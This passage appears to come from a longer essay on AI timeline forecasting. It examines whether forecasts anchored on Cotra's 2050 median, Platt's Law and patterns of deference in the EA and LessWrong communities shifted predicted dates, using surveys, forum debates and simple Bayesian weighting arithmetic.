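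Some people with no obvious reason to have read the report now also forecast early dates. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 survey by the Institute for Security and Technology, found that most respondents expected AGI-like systems within a few years. Recent AI systems are more likely to be the common cause of these early forecasts than anything published in 2020.

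The Forecasting Research Institute's newer panel of experts, which began in June 2025, may eventually allow a better test. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that participants wrote more than 460,000 words of explanation in the first three surveys. A researcher could search those explanations for Cotra's report and compare the forecasts of people who mention it with those of similar people who don't. The panel's best-known result is less useful here. The average expert reportedly gave a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030, but the question asked what share of the panel would choose that description at the end of 2030, so participants were forecasting each other's opinions.

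### Always thirty years away

Forecasts could also be too late if forecasters always put AI thirty years away, rather than near a fixed date such as 2050. Yudkowsky made this objection to Cotra's forecast in December 2021, in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*. He cited "Platt's Law", named after the writer Charles Platt, which holds that any forecast will put strong AI thirty years after the forecast is made. Cotra's median of 2050, published in 2020, fits it exactly.

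This was part of Yudkowsky's larger objection that engineers achieve things by completely different mechanisms from nature's, so the computation in a brain is very weak evidence of when AI will match it. If he is right, the biological figures hardly constrain the date, and a modeller choosing many uncertain inputs may arrive at whatever date feels reasonable.

He returned to the subject in December 2025 in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, complaining that Open Philanthropy's position in 2020 had centred on a median "30 years later". A researcher who replied accepted that as a rough summary of the foundation's view, but remembered only Cotra's report giving about thirty years. The researcher recalled that another Open Philanthropy report, which estimated the chance of AGI without detailed assumptions about how AI works, gave a much longer timeline, and that Davidson's gave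 a shorter one. Someone who had worked on Davidson's model added that its basic argument was in place by December 2021, so the foundation had not simply waited until ChatGPT came out to take earlier dates seriously.

In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala looked for such a habit in *How We're Predicting AI – or Failing To*. They collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI and found that over a third placed it 15 to 25 years ahead. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) ask whether today's early dates reflect real updating or the same tendency. Their RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, was drafted mainly by language models.

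Armstrong and Sotala's paper is weaker evidence than its frequent citation suggests. They also concluded that experts' predictions looked just like everyone else's, but in 2016 Grace showed that this rested on a misread column in their spreadsheet, and they acknowledged the error. Her correction concerned who made the predictions, not the dates predicted. However, collecting published predictions introduces a bias of its own, because a person who expects AI in twenty years has more reason to announce it than one who expects it in two hundred. A cluster at 15 to 25 years also does not support a law about thirty years, and Cotra's date lies outside that cluster.

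Predicting that AGI is the same number of years away each time isn't always a mistake. A forecaster who assumes a constant yearly chance of AGI and learns nothing new should keep giving the same number. It becomes a mistake only if the forecaster keeps that number when the evidence has changed.

The distance varies across surveys from the past decade or so. For the earliest survey in the table below, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2025) questioned AI experts in 2012 and 2013. Two academic surveys, by Gruetzemacher and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues, date from 2018 and 2019.

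| Source of forecast | Made in | Median | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Bostrom | 2012–13 | 2040–2050 | 27–38 |
| AI Impacts | 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| Gruetzemacher and colleagues | 2018 | 2068 | 50 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 2019 | 2060 | 41 |
| Cotra | 2020 | 2050 | 30 |
| AI Impacts | 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| Tournament superforecasters | 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
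| AI safety leaders | 2026 | 2033 | 7 |

The respondents and definitions vary, so small differences between rows mean little, but the distances range from 7 to 50 years. The three AI Impacts surveys are the fairest comparison because their questions hardly changed. The question format should also have encouraged a constant distance, since half the respondents in each survey gave probabilities for fixed numbers of years ahead. If respondents had anchored on those numbers, the forecast date would have moved six years later between 2016 and 2022. Instead, it moved one year earlier over that period and another thirteen years earlier by the third survey.

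In November 2026 the AI Futures Project's forecasters all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). They define this as roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AIs, even if the humans were the best in the world. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given this a 50% chance before 2029. They moved their dates earlier because METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, mostly thanks to AI. Forecasts anchored to 2050, or to a fixed number of years away, would not have changed in this way.

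### Whether the habit shaped 2050 itself

The habit could still have influenced Cotra in 2020, even if it didn't last. Medians from about 2040 to 2090 were defensible under her model, and its result was close to what she already believed. Müller and Bostrom's respondents had also settled on the 2040s some years earlier.

However, her forecast of thirty years was shorter than the usual expert estimate at the time. The three surveys between 2016 and 2019 gave 41 to 50 years, so someone who wanted an unremarkable date would have chosen one in the 2060s. Her largest known mistake was assuming that algorithms would improve slowly, and the reasons she gave for it had nothing to do with the final date. Old versions of her spreadsheet would be better evidence than either point. If they showed that she repeatedly changed the weights after seeing the output, and that each change brought the median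 back to about 2050, Yudkowsky's suspicion would look much stronger.

Her method tends to push the date back slightly each time someone repeats it, because of the flaw that Schneider-Joseph noticed in her comparison of natural and artificial systems. In the worked example for the medium-horizon hypothesis, the training run became affordable in 2045. If someone repeated the calculation in 2030, applied the same requirement to 2030's algorithms, and kept the same spending and price trends, the training run would become affordable in about 2047 or 2048. The date would have moved back two or three years after ten years, whereas under Platt's Law it would have moved back ten.

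Cotra also didn't keep to thirty years. Her next median, given in 2022, was 2040, or 18 years away, whereas a forecaster who always said thirty years would have given 2052.

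## Whose forecasts people said they deferred to

Asking people where their dates came from is more direct than comparing the dates that different groups give, which can only hint at their source. In October 2022 Sam Clarke, an AI governance researcher, asked readers of the EA Forum and LessWrong whose views on AI timelines they deferred to.

Clarke (2022), in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, suspected that few people who quoted a date had formed an independent impression, and noticed that they rarely said how they arrived at it. People might therefore be treating each other's dates as separate evidence when all of them came from perhaps ten people.

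### How one forecast can pass for five

Suppose five people each give a median of 2050 for TAI. The first worked it out from her own research, and her forecasts are typically wrong by 12 years. The other four trust her and repeat her date. A listener who thinks all five worked independently will expect their average to be wrong by 12/√5, or about 5.4 years. The average is still typically wrong by 12 years, because the four who repeated the date added no evidence.

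Now suppose the listener's own evidence points to 2032, with a typical error of 10 years. As in the earlier example, he should give a single forecast of 2050 a weight of about 0.4 and publish 2039. If he believes he has heard five independent forecasts, he will instead use a weight of

10² / (12²/5 + 10²) ≈ 0.78

and publish 2046. He will also think his typical error has fallen below 5 years, when it is really almost 10.

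His date is seven years later than the evidence justifies, as an anchored forecaster's might be. But his only mistake was about where the other dates came from. Once somebody corrects him, he should move his date all the way to 2039, whereas an anchored forecaster would probably move only part of the way.

Few people copy a date outright, but partial copying does nearly as much damage. If the errors of any two forecasts have a correlation of ρ, then n equally accurate forecasts are worth

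n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, five forecasts are worth about 1.7, and no number of forecasts is ever worth more than two.

Clarke expected this to make people overconfident, so they would update too little on new evidence. People who mostly talked to each other might also converge on a date for no good reason. And because people rarely discussed how they deferred, few had to check whether their approach made sense.

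The proposed remedy was for people to say whose view they were repeating. In one of Clarke's sample answers, the speaker defers to Cotra because she seems to have given the question more thought than anyone else. One forecaster explained on the EA Forum that he usually states probabilities close to the view he would hold without deferring to anyone, to avoid starting a cascade. Taking other people's opinions into account would make his distribution a bit wider and his median later.

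### The October 2022 survey

Clarke (2023) published the results the following March in *Deference on AI timelines*. The 91 respondents named the sources they deferred to most, second-most and third-most, and could name themselves if they relied on their independent impression.

Clarke and a colleague, McCaffary, scored the answers in two ways. They counted how often each name appeared, and they also gave three points for a first place, two for a second and one for a third. The two methods can rank people differently. For example, someone with ten first places and someone with thirty third places would both score 30 points, but the second person would have three times as many mentions. Here the order changed a little, but the overall pattern stayed the same.

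Respondents named themselves and Cotra most often, each at least twice as often as anyone else. Kokotajlo, Karnofsky, Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano came next, each named at least about twice as often as anyone further down the list. Christiano is the alignment researcher whose summary of an older study Cotra had used to estimate algorithmic progress. Respondents named Metaculus and the AI Impacts surveys less often than Clarke had expected.

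Clarke then grouped sources whose views depend on similar assumptions or arguments. One cluster contained Cotra, Karnofsky, Christiano and the biological anchors report, which some respondents had named separately from Cotra, its author. Another contained Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which he co-founded. Kokotajlo had a cluster to himself. The grouping is sensible, but it doesn't remove the double counting. Someone who named Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano added three mentions to the first cluster, even though all three answers may have rested on one argument. Kokotajlo had also used Cotra's spreadsheet to get his date of about 2030, so people who deferred to him were relying partly on her framework.

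Anyone who saw the forum post could respond, and Clarke thought the sample was probably unrepresentative even of forum users. Readers of these forums were unusually likely to know Cotra's work. In a comment on *Deference on AI timelines*, Vasco Grilo pointed out that Epoch AI had given less weight to Cotra, and more to Metaculus and the forecasting group Samotsvety, than these respondents did. He presumably meant Epoch AI's list of judgement-based forecasts, since Cotra's model had half the weight on its list of models.

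Respondents may also have exaggerated their independence. Clarke had expected fewer people to name themselves and wondered whether people with their own views were more eager to answer, "because it's cool to say you have inside views". A commenter, jtm, suspected that anonymity would not solve this, because people may not want to admit even to themselves that they have no view, and suggested retitling the results "Who do people claim to defer to?" Some of the less popular people on the list probably also deferred to the popular ones. Both problems would make Cotra's influence look smaller than it was.

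It was also unclear what counted as an independent impression. In another of Clarke's sample answers, an imagined person reflects for half an hour, puts her own numbers into Cotra's framework and gets a median of 2030. She could reasonably have named herself, Cotra or the report. She rejects Cotra's date but keeps most of Cotra's assumptions, and forecasts made this way are the most likely to pass on an input taken from someone else.

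The survey's main limitation is that it recorded respondents' order of preference but not how much weight they gave each source. A respondent who deferred to three sources could rank Cotra first while giving her anywhere from just over a third of the weight to nearly all of it. Respondents also didn't give forecast dates, so nobody can compare the medians of people who named Cotra with the medians of those who didn't.

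Even Cotra's popularity is hard to interpret, because she had moved her median to 2040 in August, two months before the survey. Respondents who deferred to her and had kept up with her views were deferring to the 2040 median. Those who named the biological anchors report may have meant its 2050 median or its method with different numbers.

### Whether 2050 governed Open Philanthropy

In December 2025, Yudkowsky made a much stronger claim about the report's influence. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he wrote that Open Philanthropy and effective altruists in Oxford had formed bad beliefs about AI through invalid reasoning and had let those beliefs control funding. His main example on timelines was Cotra's thirty-year median. He recalled foundation staff telling him in person that her report represented Open Philanthropy's view, and that MIRI should expect funding decisions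 to be based on roughly that view.

He asked insiders to contradict him with evidence from before the release of ChatGPT. To change his mind, they would have to show that people who forecast earlier dates had ever held real power over large amounts of money or over what the foundation promoted, not just that staff had been free to disagree.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher now at Google DeepMind, partly conceded the charge, accepting thirty years as a rough summary of the foundation's view in about 2020. He wrote that some communities had certainly deferred a lot to the foundation's views. He attributed this more to its staff's reputation as good thinkers than to its money, and said that many people on LessWrong deferred to Yudkowsky for similar reasons. He thought both groups underestimated how much they deferred. If he was right, some of the people who named themselves in Clarke's survey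 were mistaken, not just boasting.

Neither Shah nor Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research accepted that the median had controlled the grants. Shlegeris had the impression that most of the foundation's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at scenarios in which AI arrived sooner and posed more risk than the foundation's supposed view implied. He cited a 2016 post in which Karnofsky said that AI risk was such a high priority partly because he saw a greater than 10% chance of advanced AI within twenty years. Karnofsky replied that between 2016 and 2022 he had spent significant time on what the foundation should do if it had ten, five or three years left.

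A funder whose median is 2050 can still have good reason to fund short-timeline work. If it gives TAI a 15% chance of arriving by 2036, as Cotra did in 2020, and expects a grant to do six times as much good if TAI comes that early, the early years account for 0.15 × 6 = 0.9 units of expected benefit and all later years for 0.85. More than half the grant's expected value then comes from a scenario the funder considers unlikely. The foundation's spending is therefore poor evidence about its staff's medians, and money for short-timeline work doesn't show that those medians were free of anchoring.

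Yudkowsky was not satisfied, and argued that funders who say they expect AI to be many years away and are paying for research just in case tend to get papers that do more harm than good. By then he and his critics were mostly arguing about the value of the research, which has little to do with whether anyone anchored their forecast to 2050.

Yudkowsky suspected that grantees had adopted the foundation's date, partly because it selected people who agreed with it and partly because researchers knew where their money came from. Shah remembered the foundation trying hard to prevent this. When he was at the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which the foundation funded, he asked one of its staff what they believed about something. The staff member declined to answer because they didn't want grantees "overfitting to their beliefs". Shah found this frustrating and argued that he and his colleagues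 had plenty of opinions of their own. This is one anecdote, and Shah didn't say whether the belief concerned timelines, but the staff member evidently thought there was a real risk of influencing grantees.

Yudkowsky suggested that paid forecasters might have told the foundation what it wanted to hear, but outsiders' forecasts don't fit this suspicion very well. Another commenter replied that in 2022 superforecasters had expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, whereas Cotra had predicted a $1 billion run in 2025. Forecasters trying to please the foundation should have come much closer to her figure. Yudkowsky answered that the foundation might have signalled that it wanted them to disagree by giving later dates, but accepted that he should also shift somewhat towards the simpler explanation that the superforecasters were honestly wrong.

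### Dates that people kept to themselves

Some forecasts made before Cotra's public one were kept private. One commenter remembered a confidential talk in 2018 by about two people who worked closely with Open Philanthropy. The speakers wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on secrecy because they feared that openness would convince others that AI was important but not that it was dangerous. The philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of effective altruism, had the impression that people around Open Philanthropy generally expected AI sooner than the date in Cotra's report.

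If these memories are accurate, the published forecasts were a sample that leaned late. Someone who deferred to them could weight every date correctly, as far as an outsider could judge, and still end up with a median that was too late.

The best evidence of what people privately believed comes from Toby Ord, a philosopher then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In 2017 he asked well-known members of its staff to draw their probability curves for AGI without seeing each other's. He reported in a reply to *Contradict my take on OpenPhil’s past AI beliefs* that the eight medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle of these is 2034, 16 years before the date Cotra published in 2020.

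Hiding the curves prevented people from copying during the exercise, but colleagues who had talked about AI for years were not independent. MacAskill recalled a "timelines scare" in 2017, when a couple of leading safety researchers argued that AGI might be five years away. The colleagues' earlier conversations could partly explain why three of them answered 2034. Still, the exercise is evidence against Yudkowsky's description of Oxford, and it would have been a good baseline for a later comparison. If the same eight people had drawn their curves again in 2021, and both the early and late curves had moved towards 2050, that would have been much better evidence of a pull towards that date than anyone's memory.

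### How much weight a weak argument deserves

Shah still says the biggest influences on his timelines are METR's time horizons and the work that began with the biological anchors report. He considers that approach to forecasting AI deeply flawed but better than any other people have tried. He argued that most people in 2020 had only vague opinions on the subject, so even an error-prone argument with some connection to reality could justify a large change of mind.

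The formula for the correct weight partly supports him. If a forecaster's own guess is typically wrong by 40 years and Cotra's estimate by 12, the weight on Cotra's date should be 40²/(12² + 40²), or about 0.92. A person who simply adopted 2050 in 2020 may have been following Bayes' rule almost exactly.

Another commenter objected that the best available argument can still be a bad one. People can produce weak arguments for any year, so hearing one for 2050 is little reason to expect TAI in 2050. In the formula, Cotra's typical error might then also be 40 years, which would cut the weight to one half. The two agreed on most of the principle once they had sorted out what each meant by a "crazy" argument. The remaining question was how reliable Cotra's method is, which is hard to answer for a reader who defers because she can't judge the method.

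Shah also described deferring on one input, Cotra's estimate of how far the algorithms of 2020 fell short of the brain. The estimate relied on an eight-page document comparing natural and artificial designs. Shah felt he couldn't reproduce its choice of comparisons and was trusting its authors. One check he wanted was to repeat the exercise for the technology of 2000 or 1950 and see whether the gap looked the same. This check concerns something close to the weakness that Schneider-Joseph found in those comparisons. Many readers presumably trusted the document as Shah did, which may be why a flaw in a widely read report went unnoticed for years.

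### Similar dates from different arguments

In August 2022, a reader of Cotra's update remarked that Cotra, people at MIRI and Metaculus users argued about timelines in very different ways but tended to give quite similar median years. The reader found all the arguments weak and thought everyone could easily be wrong at once.

Anchoring could produce this pattern. If several people each build their own argument but adjust the uncertain inputs until the date seems reasonable, they will reach similar dates by different arguments. But it isn't clear who was following whom. In 2022, Metaculus's median for general AI fell from the 2050s to 2040, and Cotra moved her forecast from 2050 to 2040 after friends had told her for two years that her timelines were too long. She may have followed her friends, or everyone may have been reacting to the same language models.

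The forecasts were also less similar than the reader's remark suggests. Of the people Clarke's respondents named most often, Cotra had a median of 2040, Karnofsky's had been 2060 in 2021, and Kokotajlo's had moved from 2029 in 2021 to 2027 by the end of 2022. Yudkowsky had given no formal median. Another participant in the 2025 discussion inferred one of 2028 to 2030, partly from an even-odds bet Yudkowsky made in 2017 that AI would kill everyone by 1 January 2030, though Yudkowsky had said the bet wasn't very serious. By his own account, his long reply to Cotra had been that neither of them knew the date and that hers was too late, so people who deferred to him could move their forecasts earlier but had no stated median to adopt.

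People who deferred to several of these forecasters could easily have ended up with similar dates, even if they disagreed about whom to trust most. For example, a reader who gives a weight of 0.5 to Cotra's 2040, 0.3 to Kokotajlo's 2029 and 0.2 to Karnofsky's 2060 gets an average of about 2041. Another reader, who trusts Kokotajlo most and uses weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 in the same order, gets about 2042. This could explain agreement among forum readers, but it explains Cotra's forecast less well because she had her own model.

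Two people can also share a median and still disagree widely. One might think TAI will come either very soon or not for a long time, and give it a 45% chance by 2030 and 55% by 2060. Another might give it 5% by 2030 and 95% by 2050. Both could have a median of 2040, but they would disagree about almost every practical decision. And readers could compare only the dates that people were willing to state, so if those who expected AGI within ten years often kept quiet, the stated dates would look more alike than people's opinions were.

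### When deference turns into anchoring

Someone who defers to Cotra should change their date when she changes hers. A person who adopted 2050 in 2020 purely out of trust in her should therefore have moved to 2040 in August 2022. Anyone who still said 2050 in Clarke's survey period and said they were deferring to Cotra was relying on a forecast she had given up.

The update was only two months old, so many such people may not have heard of it. Asking respondents for Cotra's current median would have helped separate those who were out of date from those who had anchored. Anyone who answered 2050 would be out of date and should change their own forecast when corrected. A respondent who knew the median was now 2040, still forecast 2050, and couldn't name any evidence for the difference would probably have anchored. Karnofsky's apparent move from 2060 to about 2031 would provide a clearer test,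 because people who trusted him in 2022 and still do should have shortened their forecasts by nearly thirty years.

Deference can also spread one person's anchoring to people who haven't anchored themselves. In 2022, Cotra admitted she had an incentive to update slowly. If her evidence pointed to 2035 but she stopped at 2040, anyone who gave her date a weight of 0.4 would have forecast a date two years too late, even if they handled their information perfectly.

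Kokotajlo once asked readers of one of his posts for both their independent impressions and their overall views. The dates in their independent impressions were notably earlier. This suggests that the readers were knowingly making their forecasts later because of other people's opinions, though Kokotajlo considered the evidence weak and the readers had chosen to take part.
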